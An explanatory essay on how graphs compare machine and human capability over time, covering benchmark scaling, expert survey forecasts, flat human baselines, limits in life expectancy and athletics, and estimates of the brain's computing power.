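# Comparing computer and human capability over time, and whether the curves cross

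## What the graphs plot and what a crossing means

Most graphs that compare computers with people over time plot years on the horizontal axis and capability on the vertical axis. The machine curve rises, the human line stays flat, and the curve passes the line at some past or projected date. A *crossing* is the point at which a machine's score on a stated measure first exceeds the score of a stated group of people. Computers overtook people at arithmetic generations ago and still fail at some work that people can do, so there is no single crossing, although popular writing often describes one year in which computers overtake humanity. The date of a crossing means little unless the reader knows what the graph measures and which people it compares with the machine.

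A well-known example is *Test scores of AI systems on various capabilities relative to human performance*, a graph from Our World in Data, a website that publishes statistics on long-run change. It covers twelve benchmarks from 1998 to 2023. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of test tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare artificial intelligence (AI) systems. The tasks include recognising handwritten digits, transcribing conversational speech and solving school-level word problems in mathematics. For each benchmark, the graph compares AI scores with a *human baseline*, the score that a group of people obtained on the same test.

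Because the scoring rules differ, the makers of the graph put all twelve tests on a common scale. They set the human baseline at 0 and the first AI score at −100. If *s* is a system's raw score, *h* the human baseline and *s₀* the first system's score, this amounts to plotting

100 × (*s* − *h*) / (*h* − *s₀*).

The formula puts every test on the same scale, but it hides how far the first AI system scored below people on each one. Suppose two tests each have a human baseline of 90%, and the first AI system scored 40% on one and 80% on the other. A later system that scores 65% on the first test and 85% on the second appears at −50 on both, although it has 25 points left to gain on one and 5 on the other. A steep curve on such a graph may therefore reflect a test on which the first system already came close to people. The human line stays at zero in every year because the formula puts it there.

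### The measure, the unit, the people and their tools

Anyone who draws a graph of this kind makes four choices, whether or not the caption mentions them.

The choice of measure matters most. *Machine Intelligence and Human Intelligence* (Nishio, 2017), notes for a university lecture in Tokyo, gives some deliberately simple cases. If the vertical axis measures exact recall, a one-gigabyte memory stick beats everyone alive, since it can hold a billion digits of pi. If the axis measures speed of calculation, a 250-yen microcomputer that performs 20 million additions a second beats people too. With memory and calculation combined, a computer can find every page containing a given word in a 10,000-page book faster than any reader.

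We can't say whether the curves cross if the axis is labeled "intelligence" and the term has no further definition. Nishio observes that this vagueness makes it easy to assume that people are still ahead. Nothing a machine does can count against that assumption, because nobody has said what would. The remedy is to list specific tasks that require thought and compare computers with people on each one. Nishio already thought in 2017 that computers had passed people on quite a few of them.

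The unit affects the shape of the curve. The percentage of correct answers can't exceed 100, so a machine's curve has to flatten near the top however fast the systems improve. The same improvement looks larger as an error rate, because going from 98% to 99% correct seems trivial but halves the errors from 2% to 1%. On a single test, the choice of unit doesn't change when a past crossing happened, since whoever has more right answers also has fewer wrong ones. But it can change a forecast considerably, because a straight line extended through the percentages will generally reach the human baseline in a different year from one extended through the logarithm of the error rate.

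The *reference group* is the people who stand for "human" in the comparison. They may be average adults, experts, the best individual in the world, or a committee. A machine can pass the average adult long before it passes the best specialist, and a graph with a single human line can show only one of those dates. Most definitions don't specify this group precisely, but *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), a report on a 2019 survey of machine-learning researchers, does. Its definition of human-level machine intelligence requires machines to do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do each task in 2019. It takes its list of tasks from O*NET, an American database of occupations. Because the definition compares machines only with 2019 workers, the human side cannot improve.

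Finally, a comparison may use people's *unaided performance*, which is what they achieve without computers or AI systems, or their *aided performance*, which is what they achieve with them. Computers surpassed accountants working with pencils long ago, but an accountant can now use the computer's arithmetic through a spreadsheet, so Nishio saw little use in racing machines against "flesh-and-blood" people.

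### Four claims that share a name

Even after the maker of a graph has settled all of this for one test, the claim that "machines have passed people" may mean that machines do better on one task, on the average of many tasks, on every task, or on every task at lower cost.

An invented example shows how these differ. Suppose people score 70 on each of four tasks, and a machine scores 100, 95, 90 and 20. The machine has passed people on three of the tasks, and also on average, with a mean score of about 76. It has not passed them on every task, because it trails by 50 points on the fourth. And if running it on the first task costs ten times a worker's wage, an employer has no reason to prefer it even for that task.

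The four dates come in a fixed order if the reference group stays the same and machines, once ahead on a task, stay ahead. Machines can't be ahead on average without being ahead on at least one task, so the earliest crossing on a single task comes no later than the crossing on the average. Machines that are ahead on every task are also ahead on average, so the crossing on every task comes no earlier than the crossing on the average. Also requiring lower cost can only push the date back.

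The date for "every task" is the date for the slowest task, so a single task can delay it indefinitely even while the average rises sharply. To compute the average, someone has to put chess, translation and laundry on a common scale and decide how much each counts, and different weights can give different dates from the same results.

Nishio also considers a graph whose vertical axis shows the share of human abilities that machines have matched, instead of performance on one of them. People tend to automate the easy abilities first, so those that remain are mostly hard, and the curve may slow as it nears 100% even while computers keep getting faster. Incentives may slow it too. AlphaGo, the program that beat leading professionals at the board game Go, brought its makers a great deal of publicity, but a second game of equal difficulty would bring less, and a company might reasonably not bother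 with it. This argument is plausible but has no data behind it, and a general system that learns many tasks at once would weaken it, since nobody would have to pay for each task separately. Still, it shows that exponential growth in some underlying quantity need not produce exponential growth in the share of abilities matched.

AI research is now an example of a partial crossing. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes AI systems that, working on their own, found better solutions to an AI safety research problem than human experts had. It also notes that GPT-6, a recent OpenAI model, fails some of the company's research debugging tasks, which experienced researchers can complete in hours or days. Someone could therefore truthfully either announce or deny a crossing in AI research.

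Both the public and AI company staff seem readier to expect AI to achieve one spectacular feat than to do most of an ordinary job. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026), a survey note from the AI company Anthropic, found that 39% of US adults expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, but only 5% of US workers expect it to be able to do at least 80% of their own current work by then. Among Anthropic's staff, the figures were 91% and over half. Part of the gap may come from workers having their own reasons for thinking their jobs are hard to automate.

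### What experts predict when the question changes

Researchers have most often asked experts when the strictest claim will come true, namely that machines can do every task at lower cost than people. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, surveyed AI researchers on this question in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports the 2023 survey, in which 2,778 people who had recently published at six leading AI venues took part.

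The survey had two versions of the question. One was about "high-level machine intelligence", which arrives when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The other was about "full automation of labor", which arrives when "all occupations are fully automatable". An occupation is fully automatable when "unaided machines can accomplish it better and more cheaply than human workers". Both versions included instructions to disregard anything for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as sitting on a jury, and to "Think feasibility, not adoption." Neither version specifies whether the human workers are typical or outstanding, or whether they may use computers, since "unaided" applies only to the machines.

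Respondents either named the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of the event, or gave its probability for three fixed years. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth probability curve to each person's three points, averaged the curves, and read off the year in which the average reached 50%. That year is the midpoint of a pooled forecast, not the median respondent's answer, though people often call it the median date. It was 2047 for every task (1,714 respondents) and 2116 for all occupations (774 respondents).

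AI Impacts collected answers for the next round in December 2024 but did not publish them until September 2026. According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a report on the Hungarian business news site Portfolio, the date for every task had moved to 2042 and the date for all occupations to 2098.

| Survey round | 50% date, every task | 50% date, all occupations | Gap in years | Source |
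|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 | Grace and colleagues |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 | Grace and colleagues |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 | Grace and colleagues |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 | Portfolio |

The gap is hard to defend as a considered view of the future. Occupations consist of tasks, so if machines could do every task better and more cheaply, it is difficult to see which occupation would remain, let alone for half a century. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which covers the first round of the survey, used the same sentence about every task with 352 respondents and also reported a far later date for full automation.

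Grace and colleagues write that they do not know what explains the difference, but they point to two other ways in which the questions differed. Only the version about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. And people who got the version about occupations had first considered truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and had tried to think of a job that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking through specific jobs may make the end of all jobs seem more remote. In the preprint of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) add that "occupation" may have brought physical work to mind where "task" did not, or that some respondents may have estimated when employers would adopt the machines, despite being told not to. In *AI Impacts Survey*, the blogger thezvi asked whether respondents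 really expected machines that do everything better than people to go unused for several generations, and suspected that they had chosen not to think about it too hard.

A smaller change of wording also affected the forecasts. Half of the participants gave the years in which a milestone would reach given probabilities, and the other half gave probabilities for given years. For every task, the people who gave years put the 50% point 17 years away, and those who gave probabilities put it 34 years away. Nobody knows which format is more accurate, so AI Impacts weights them equally. The statistical analysis adds further uncertainty. Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that fitting the individual curves and combining them both involve judgement calls.

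The respondents expected single tasks to become feasible much sooner. They gave 33 of 39 tasks, including folding laundry and writing a convincing imitation of a hit song, at least an even chance of being feasible within ten years. One of the other six, solving long-standing problems in mathematics such as those that carry a Millennium Prize, was put 27 years away, three years later than the date they gave for "every task". Perhaps respondents reasoned that human workers cannot do this either, and so left it out of "every task". The mismatch may equally be another sign that people do not check their answers to broad questions against their answers to narrow ones.

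It still seems reasonable to read the surveys as evidence of which way expert opinion is moving. The forecast date for every task came 13 years closer between 2022 and 2023 and another five by the end of 2024, and since the wording stayed nearly constant, that movement probably reflects a real change of opinion. But it seems reasonable to put little weight on the latest date, 2042, as a date for the crossing. In the 2023 survey, asking about "occupations" instead of "tasks" shifted the answer by 69 years, far more than any change between rounds. Portfolio also reports that about 10% of the researchers invited to the latest survey replied, that 1,580 of the replies entered the analysis, and that the survey probably underrepresents people at the leading AI companies, who now publish less at the venues from which AI Impacts drew its names.

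Measurements of machines and people are more reliable, though each kind covers only part of the question. The oldest kind compares computing power with estimates for the human brain. Chess, Go and other games have ratings for both machines and people, and chess records make it possible to track human play since 1890. Benchmarks give test scores, which statisticians can combine into a single scale of ability, and more recent work measures machines by the length of the tasks they complete. Intelligence tests show how successive generations have scored, and experiments with computer users show what people achieve with a machine's help. All of these comparisons need a line for humans, which most graphs draw flat.

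## What a flat human line assumes

A flat human line makes the date of a crossing easy to work out. Suppose people lead a machine by 80 points on some test and the machine gains 10 points a year. If people do not improve, the machine catches them after 8 years. If people gain 2 points a year, the gap shrinks by 8 points a year and the machine needs 10 years. If they gain 5 points a year, it needs 16. If they gain 10 points a year, the gap stays at 80 points and the curves never cross.

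In symbols, if *G* is the gap, *m* the machine's yearly gain and *h* the yearly gain of the people, the number of years to the crossing is

*G* / (*m* − *h*).

The error from assuming a flat human line therefore depends on the ratio of *h* to *m*. The curves take a quarter longer to cross than they would with a flat human line if humans improve at a fifth of the machine's pace, and ten times as long if humans improve at nine-tenths of it.

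Many measures of computing grow by doubling instead of by a fixed number of points. A machine that starts at 1 and doubles every year would pass a flat human level of 1,000 after about 10.0 years. If the human level started at 1,000 and grew by 2% a year, the machine would pass it after about 10.3 years. People would have improved by more than a fifth by then, but this would delay the crossing by less than four months.

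With yearly doubling, a large mistake about the human level also moves the crossing by only a few years. If the true level is 10,000 instead of 1,000, the crossing comes 3.3 years later. Kurzweil uses this argument in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* to defend his estimate of the brain's computing power. He says an error of several orders of magnitude would move his dates by only "a relatively small number of years". The argument works only if the doubling continues until computers reach the human level.

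A flat human line is a harmless simplification when the machine improves many times faster than people until it passes them, but it is risky when the machine has slowed down, as often happens near the top of a test with a maximum score. If 5 points remain and the machine now gains 1 point a year, a human gain of half a point a year doubles the wait from 5 years to 10. People may also improve in a single jump, for instance when they get a new tool. A jump of 40 points would delay the crossing by four years for a machine that gains 10 points a year.

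When both curves are moving at similar speeds, the crossing date is very sensitive to small errors in either trend. *Are We Reaching the Limits of Homo sapiens?* (Marck, Antero and colleagues, 2017), a review of long-run trends in the human body, gives an example from athletics. In 2004, Tatem and colleagues assumed that times in the 100 metres fall in a straight line, and concluded that women would outrun men by 2156. But women's performances had already begun to level off in the mid-1980s. A falling straight line also eventually reaches zero seconds, so it is not a sensible guide to a date 150 years away.

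### What a change of scale does to the curves

We only need to know whether the machine or the human is ahead to say that the machine has crossed the human line, but to say that it is speeding up, we need to know how big its improvements are, which depends on the scale used to measure them.

Suppose a machine completes one task an hour in year 0 and doubles its speed every year, while people complete six tasks an hour throughout.

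| | Tasks per hour | Doublings since year 0 | Minutes per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine, year 0 | 1 | 0 | 60 |
| Machine, year 1 | 2 | 1 | 30 |
| Machine, year 2 | 4 | 2 | 15 |
| Machine, year 3 | 8 | 3 | 7.5 |
| Machine, year 4 | 16 | 4 | 3.75 |
| People, every year | 6 | 2.6 | 10 |

The machine passes people between years 2 and 3 in every column, but its progress looks different in each. It accelerates in tasks per hour, with yearly gains of 1, 2, 4 and 8. It is steady in doublings. It slows down in minutes per task, since the machine saves 30 minutes in the first year and less than 4 in the fourth.

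As with percentages and error rates, the crossing date is the same in every column because each column applies the same transformation to the machine's and the people's results, so whichever is ahead stays ahead. In minutes per task, the lower number is better. The slopes, however, can differ between columns.

A claim about acceleration therefore needs a scale with equal units. On an *interval scale*, such as degrees Celsius, equal differences stand for equal amounts, so we can compare this year's gain with last year's. A *ratio scale*, such as weight or time, also has a true zero, so we can calculate percentage growth. Few test scores clearly meet either condition. Nobody knows, for example, whether the step from 40% to 50% correct represents as much ability as the step from 80% to 90%. Even with ratio scales, the choice of quantity matters. Tasks per hour and minutes per task are both ratio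 scales, but the same progress can speed up on one and slow down on the other, so anyone who claims that machines are speeding up has to say which quantity they mean.

Kurzweil illustrates the effect with two charts of the same data, the number of computers connected to the Internet. On ordinary axes, the number seems flat until the mid-1990s and then rises sharply. On a logarithmic axis, the growth is visible years earlier and looks regular. He considers the logarithmic chart the better guide to the future, but that assumes growth will continue at a constant rate, which the choice of axis can't prove.

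Transforming individual scores before averaging them can change when the curves cross, or whether they cross at all. Suppose a machine does 100 tasks an hour of one kind and 1 of another, while a person does 30 of each. The machine's average is 50.5, so it is ahead. But if we average the logarithms of the scores and convert back, the machine's average is 10 and the person is ahead.

### Four reasons for a flat line

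Human lines come out flat for very different reasons, and a graph rarely shows which one applies.

Some people draw the line flat because they regard human capability as a biological constant. The inventor and technology forecaster Kurzweil states this assumption in Edge's *The Intelligent Universe*. He puts the combined computing power of all human brains at about 10²⁶ calculations per second and adds, "Biological intelligence is fixed, because it's an old, mature paradigm". On that basis he expected machines to overtake people in the 2020s, at least in hardware. If computing power doubles every year, the assumption barely affects the date of the crossing, since even a one-third increase in the number of human brains would delay it by only about five months.

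But human performance can change even if human biology doesn't. According to Marck and colleagues, adults born in 1996 were on average 8 to 9 centimetres taller than those born in 1896. A century is too short for much genetic change, and they attribute the growth mainly to better nutrition, hygiene and healthcare in childhood. Schooling and practice might likewise change what people achieve with the same kind of brain.

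Other lines are flat because someone measured the human baseline only once, as with most AI benchmarks, and the maker of the graph extended that score across all later years. A line drawn from one measurement can't show whether people have improved.

A line can also be flat because someone keeps resetting the scale. Publishers of intelligence tests periodically set the average score back to 100, so the average stays at 100 however many questions people can answer. Percentiles also hide such changes, because the median person is always at the 50th.

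Finally, researchers may measure comparable groups of people repeatedly and find no change, as with the long flat stretch in the quality of professional Go play. Only this kind of flatness is evidence of a *plateau*, a period in which human capability on a measure does not rise. The evidence is weaker if most people already get nearly everything right, because the test then can't show an improvement.

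Whether the human line is flat also depends on whom researchers measure, even for the same kind of ability. Marck and colleagues report that elite athletic performances have stopped improving, while the endurance and strength of young men in Western Europe and Scandinavia have declined.

### Why a rising curve hides its ceiling

A plateau in human performance does not prove that there is a *ceiling*, a level that human capability cannot exceed. People may stop improving because they have reached one, but also because they have stopped trying, lack a better method, or follow rules that forbid one. A ceiling is even harder to detect when performance is still rising.

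A *logistic curve* shows the difficulty. It is an S-shaped curve that climbs quickly and then levels off towards a ceiling, *K*. If it starts at 5 and has a growth rate of 0.2 a year, its value after *t* years is

*K* / (1 + (*K*/5 − 1) × *e*^(−0.2*t*)).

The table gives the values for ceilings of 100 and 200, and for exponential growth at the same rate with no ceiling at all.

| Year | Ceiling of 100 | Ceiling of 200 | No ceiling |
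|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 5 | 12.5 | 13.0 | 13.6 |
| 10 | 28.0 | 31.9 | 36.9 |
| 15 | 51.4 | 68.0 | 100.4 |
| 20 | 74.2 | 116.7 | 273.0 |
| 30 | 95.5 | 182.4 | 2,017.1 |

At year 5, the two curves with ceilings are half a point apart, which is less than the error in most measurements of human ability. At year 10, they are still only about 4 points apart, although one ceiling is twice as high as the other.

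In practice the problem is worse, because a forecaster has to estimate the growth rate from the same data. A curve with a ceiling of 200 and a slightly lower growth rate, 0.185, is at 12.1 in year 5 and 28.0 in year 10. At both points it almost matches the curve with a ceiling of 100, but it reaches 174 by year 30. A forecaster can estimate the ceiling reliably only once the curve has begun to bend, and the curve with a ceiling of 100 does not pass its steepest point until nearly year 15.

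Even a visible bend may be temporary. Kurzweil argues that each computing technology follows an S-curve and flattens out, but a new technology then starts another curve, so the overall trend keeps rising. He is writing about machines, but human achievement can follow the same pattern when people find a new method.

### Limits to life expectancy that people passed

Life expectancy and sport offer long records of human performance outside computing. In both, experts have claimed that people were close to a limit.

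*Life expectancy* at birth usually means the average age newborns would reach if the death rates in their year of birth applied throughout their lives. In *Broken limits to life expectancy*, Oeppen and Vaupel (2002) found that the highest national life expectancy in the world had risen by about three months a year for 160 years, some 40 years in all, while experts repeatedly announced that it was near its limit.

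Max Roser of Our World in Data has updated their chart, which compares the record life expectancy for women with these proposed limits. Roser (2020) points out in *The rise of maximum life expectancy* that the statistician Louis Dublin put the limit at just under 65 years in 1928, when life expectancy in New Zealand had already passed 65. On average, actual life expectancy overtook a proposed limit within five years of its publication.

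Part of the explanation is that no single country stayed in the lead. Norway led in the middle of the nineteenth century, and New Zealand's non-Maori population had overtaken it by 1880. Oeppen and Vaupel argue that the apparent levelling off in various countries comes from leaders falling behind and laggards catching up. Someone who watched only one former leader could see a plateau while the world record kept rising. Oeppen told the Los Angeles Times, however, in *We Can Live Far Longer, Study Says*, that there must be a limit somewhere, but that people were nowhere near it.

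*Will life expectancy increase indefinitely by three months every year?*, a reply published by the French demographic institute INED, disputes the straight line. It argues that life expectancy rose faster while countries were defeating infectious diseases than when the main gains came from treating heart disease.

*Potential and challenges for sustainable progress in human longevity* (Bonnet, Alliger and colleagues, 2026) summarises a more recent analysis by Olshansky and colleagues (2024), which found that gains in eight countries with very high life expectancy had shrunk considerably since 1990. Olshansky and colleagues judged radical life extension implausible in this century.

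Andrade, Camarda and Pifarré i Arolas (2025) reached a similar result in *Cohort mortality forecasts indicate signs of deceleration in life expectancy gains*, which groups people in 23 rich countries by year of birth. Between the generations born in 1900 and 1938, the highest national life expectancy rose by 0.46 years with each birth year. If that had continued, people born in 1980 in the leading country could expect to live to 100. Andrade and colleagues used six methods to forecast how long people born between 1939 and 2000 will live. All six gave slower gains, by 37% to 52% in the leading country, and in none of the forecasts did any of these generations reach an average of 100.

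The forecasts could be too pessimistic. When Andrade and colleagues tested five of the methods on people born between 1919 and 1938, some of them underestimated how long those people had lived. Depending on the method, errors of that size would account for between 13% and 79% of the later shortfall. But more than half of the slowdown comes from deaths before the age of five, which are already known for everyone in the study. In Switzerland, falling mortality among young children added 0.24 years per birth year in the earlier period and only 0.07 in the later one. A death rate can't fall below zero, so once very few children die, reducing child mortality further adds little to average lifespan. This limit applies to only one source of longer life.

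Bonnet and colleagues found a different pattern when they divided 13 Western European countries into 450 regions. Average gains in life expectancy fell from about 100 days a year for men and 72 for women before the mid-2000s to 55 and 35 days by 2018–2019. But annual gains in the highest regional life expectancy fell only from 56 days in the 1990s to 48 in the 2010s for women, and rose from 64 to 96 for men.

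These results conflict less than they appear to. Andrade and colleagues compare recent generations with people born when child mortality was still falling fast, whereas Bonnet and colleagues start in 1992, after most of those gains. The European record for women is still rising, but at only about half the pace that Oeppen and Vaupel described. Here too, the result depends on the reference group. Bonnet and colleagues see a slowdown if they follow the regions that led in the 1990s, and a fairly steady rise if they select the leaders afresh each year.

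If life expectancy had a general biological ceiling, gains should slow first in the places closest to it. But in Europe, gains slowed most in the regions with the lowest life expectancy. The slowdown came mainly from people aged 55 to 74, whose risk of dying even rose in parts of Germany. *Changing life expectancy in European countries 1990–2021* also finds a slowdown after 2011 in every country it covers except Norway, but it was much smaller in some countries than in others. Bonnet and colleagues note that many experts thought progress had ended in the 1960s, before better treatment of heart disease brought large further gains. The present slowdown might end in a similar way, but that isn't guaranteed.

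### Athletic records that did level off

The case for a limit is better in sport. In *The Citius End* (2008), Berthelot, Thibault and colleagues collected 3,263 world records from 147 Olympic events between 1896 and 2007. For each event, they fitted curves in which performance improves quickly at first and then approaches a limit. They estimated that records stood at 75% of their limits in 1896 and 99% in 2007, and predicted that half of all records would be within 0.05% of their limits by 2027. In the 100 metres, that margin is about 0.005 seconds.

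These percentages are open to some doubt. The equation assumes that a limit exists, so a good fit can't show that there is one. The interval around the forecast date of 2027 runs from 2002 to 2120. Most events also needed two or three successive curves, averaging about 26 years each, because improvement slowed and then picked up again. Berthelot and colleagues took each limit from the last curve, and someone who had done the same several decades earlier would probably have announced a limit too soon.

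The raw records are more persuasive. The average improvement from one record to the next fell from 2.4% in the first 30 years to 1.0% in the last ten. After 1971 the number of new records per event fell from 0.72 a year to 0.17. Meanwhile the Olympic Games grew from 240 competitors in 1896 to 11,100 in 2004, training improved and many athletes took drugs. A larger pool of competitors should raise the best performance even if the typical athlete stays the same, because it is more likely to include exceptional people. Such small improvements despite so much additional effort are good evidence of a plateau.

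Fewer records alone would be weaker evidence. *Human lifespan records are not remarkable but their durations are* applies a statistical theory of records to the longest human lives. In the theory's simplest case, each year's best result is a random draw from an unchanging distribution, and the chance that year *n* sets a record is 1/*n*. A century then brings about five records, counting the first year's result, and nearly three of them fall in the first ten years. Records become rare in this example even if there is no ceiling. A long wait for a new record suggests that people are no longer improving much, but it doesn't show whether they could.

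Marck and colleagues avoid part of this problem by using the ten best performances of each year, which can fall as well as rise. In the 800 metres, the high jump and the shot put, these have been roughly flat since about 1980 for both men and women. The plateau may partly reflect doping, which they connect with the last burst of gains in the 1980s and 1990s. If drugs inflated the results of those years, clean athletes could have improved since then without the line rising.

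Marck and colleagues think the plateaus may be biological limits, but only as long as rules and technology stay the same. Three generations of new swimsuits improved the times of the world's best swimmers by an average of 3% before the sport banned the suits in 2010. In an exhibition race under artificial conditions, Eliud Kipchoge ran a marathon in 2:00:25, about 2% faster than the official record at the time, 2:02:57. That improvement is forty times the margin that Berthelot and colleagues expected to remain in half of all events. *Evolution of world running record performances for men and women* (Emig and Adam, 2024) reports that in ordinary competition, too, running records stagnated for two decades before better endurance produced new ones, presumably with the help of recent technology.

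### Why the two histories differ

Life expectancy is an average, and it is far below the longest life on record, that of Jeanne Calment, who died in 1997 at 122. A country can raise its life expectancy for a long time by helping more people reach ages that some already reach, without anyone outliving her. Marck and colleagues find that nobody passed 120 in the two decades after her death, although the number of people over 100 rose sharply. A world record in athletics, by contrast, improves only when someone beats the best previous performance.

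The means of improvement also differ. Medicine can use anything that works, so when progress against infections slowed, progress against heart disease could keep raising life expectancy. The rules of a sport fix the task and ban many of the aids that would make it easier. Researchers can also point to specific physical constraints on runners, such as oxygen uptake and maximum heart rate, whereas many of the failed predictions of a limit on life expectancy underestimated what medicine and public health would achieve next.

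By analogy, a flat human line is easiest to defend when it represents the world's best performers, working without aids at a fixed task that many have tried hard to master. It is harder to defend for average adults, who have more room to improve, and hardest for people who are allowed to use whatever tools become available.

A slight rise in the human line may still make little difference. Athletic records took 111 years to rise from 75% to 99% of their estimated limits, or about a quarter of a percent a year. If people improved at that rate on the task with a human level of 1,000, the machine that doubles every year would pass them only about two weeks later. On a test where people score around 80, the same rate adds a fifth of a point a year. A machine that trails by 5 points and gains 1 point a year would then take 15 months longer to catch up than if people did not improve.

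## Computing power measured against the brain

The oldest graphs comparing computers with people plot processing speed rather than test scores. They show how many calculations per second a fixed sum of money, usually $1,000, can buy, with a horizontal line at an estimate of the brain's processing rate. The vertical axis is logarithmic, so steady doubling appears as a straight line. The human line is flat because brains barely change within a few decades, but nobody has measured how high it should be, and estimates differ by factors of thousands.

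### A brain rated by its retina

The best-known estimate comes from Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, started from the retina, the thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because its job is fairly well understood and robot-vision programs do something similar. His unit was MIPS, or million instructions per second. The calculation runs as follows:

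1. The optic nerve has about a million fibres, each of which signals an edge or a movement in one small patch of the image. The retina processes about ten images a second, which makes 10 million detections a second.
2. A robot-vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes a billion instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS.
3. The brain, at 1,500 cubic centimetres, is about 100,000 times as large as the retina.
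4. Matching the brain therefore takes 1,000 × 100,000 = 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ instructions a second.

Moravec's estimate works out at 1,000 instructions a second for each of the brain's 100 billion neurons. He conceded that this is probably too little to simulate a neuron, which can fire 1,000 precisely timed pulses a second. He instead had in mind efficient programs that reproduce what groups of about a thousand neurons do together.

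The calculation assumes that the retina only detects edges and movement, and that a cubic centimetre of brain does as much computing as a cubic centimetre of retina. As a check, Moravec rated Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, at 3 million MIPS when playing chess, about a thirtieth of his figure for the brain. If Kasparov could apply his brain to chess with an efficiency of 1/30, the two should have been evenly matched, and they nearly were. But nobody had measured that efficiency. If the brain performed the equivalent of 10¹⁶ instructions a second, an efficiency of about 1/3,000 would explain the result equally well.

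The largest supercomputers of 1998 were already within a factor of a hundred of the target. But they cost tens of millions of dollars, and Moravec saw no reason to use one for work any person could do, so he asked when $1,000 would buy enough computing power. His graph of 150 machines built between 1900 and 1997 bends upwards even on a logarithmic axis. Computing power doubled every two years after the war, every 18 months in the 1980s and about every 12 months by the late 1990s. He expected that pace to produce computers suitable for humanlike robots in the 2020s, and home computers with 100 million MIPS before 2030.

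He had been making such forecasts for a quarter of a century. Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, recounts how they changed.

| Period | Basis of the estimate | Operations a second | Machine and expected date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1970s | Switching operations in brains and circuits | 10¹² | A million linked chips, about ten years after 1974, for a few billion dollars |
| Mid-1980s | Retina, scaled up by number of neurons | 10¹³ | A $10,000 computer by about 2020 or 2030 |
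| 1990s | Retina, scaled up by volume | 10¹⁴ | A $1,000 computer by about 2030 |

Between the 1980s and the 1990s, Moravec raised his estimate of the brain's computing power tenfold and cut the assumed price of a machine to match it to a tenth. Together, these changes required a hundred times as much computing per dollar. His forecast date hardly moved, because new data showed that the cost of computing had been falling faster than before. The forecast looks more stable than it was because these two large revisions happened to offset each other.

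### Counting connections instead

Kurzweil's *The Law of Accelerating Returns* reaches a higher figure by counting the connections between neurons. It multiplies 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and by 200 calculations a second at each connection, which gives 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second, 200 times Moravec's estimate.

Four years later, in *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil gave more weight to estimates like Moravec's, which start from a program that does the work of one part of the brain. Software that locates sounds as well as people do implied about 10¹⁴ calculations a second for the whole brain, and a simulation of part of the cerebellum implied 10¹⁵. He thought the method was supported by how similar these results were, and used 10¹⁶ to be cautious. For copying a particular person's mind, neuron by neuron, he allowed 10¹⁹.

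The agreement is less impressive than it sounds. The simulated piece of cerebellum contained about 10,000 neurons, so Kurzweil had to multiply the computation it needed by ten million to get a figure for the brain. This assumes that the brain's other neurons need about as much computation as those in the sample.

His chart shows the calculations per second that $1,000 buys, with horizontal lines for the brain of an insect, a mouse and a human, and for all human brains together. The top line stands at 10²⁶, which is ten billion brains at 10¹⁶ each. An appendix to the book, *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), gives the formula for the machine curve. If *S* is the number of calculations a second for $1,000, then

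log₁₀ *S* = 6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11.

The formula makes the logarithm of computing power an exponential function of the year, so the growth rate keeps rising. The curve reaches the computing power of one human brain around 2023 and of all human brains around 2049.

The machine side of this chart does not independently confirm Moravec's, because the chart's source list, *Exponential Growth of Computing, Twentieth Through Twenty-first Century*, includes his computer data. In the 2001 version, Kurzweil's curve after 2000 counts the kind of calculation that neural networks use, which he thought was at least 100 times cheaper than ordinary computing. By his reckoning, this choice brought the crossing forward by about six years.

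### How much computing would be enough

In 2020 the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith reviewed such estimates for the funder Open Philanthropy, after consulting more than 30 experts. His report, *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, measures computing power in floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s). A floating-point operation is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers stored in a form like scientific notation.

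Carlsmith asked how many FLOP/s would be enough to do any mental task the brain can do, given the right software. He did not look for the brain's exact equivalent in FLOP/s because he doubted that this idea has a single clear meaning. He compared his approach to counting the bricks in an old bridge. That many bricks are enough for a bridge, but a better design might need fewer.

| Approach | Estimate for the whole brain, FLOP/s |
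|---|---|
| Model the signals between neurons | 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ |
| Scale up Moravec's figure for the retina | 10¹² to 10¹⁵ |
| Scale up neural-network models of the retina | 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ |
| Scale up image-recognition programs, using the visual cortex | 10¹³ to 3 × 10¹⁷ |
| Compare communication in brains and in computers | 10¹⁴ or less, or 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ |
| Apply physical limits to the brain's energy use | At most about 7 × 10²¹ |

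Carlsmith gives most weight to the signals between neurons. The brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ connections, and he thinks the average neuron fires 0.1 to 1 times a second, far below Kurzweil's 200. That makes 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals a second. Allowing 1 to 100 operations per signal gives the range in the table. He expects the operations needed for learning to fall within that range too, though he is less sure.

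He is sceptical of the retina as a yardstick because it does much more than detect edges and movement. For example, it anticipates where a moving object will go and adapts to different light. Scaling up from the retina to the brain is also uncertain, because the ratio between them ranges from a thousand to a million, depending on whether one compares volume, weight, neurons, connections or energy use. Moravec's factor of 100,000 is within that range, but other choices would have been just as defensible.

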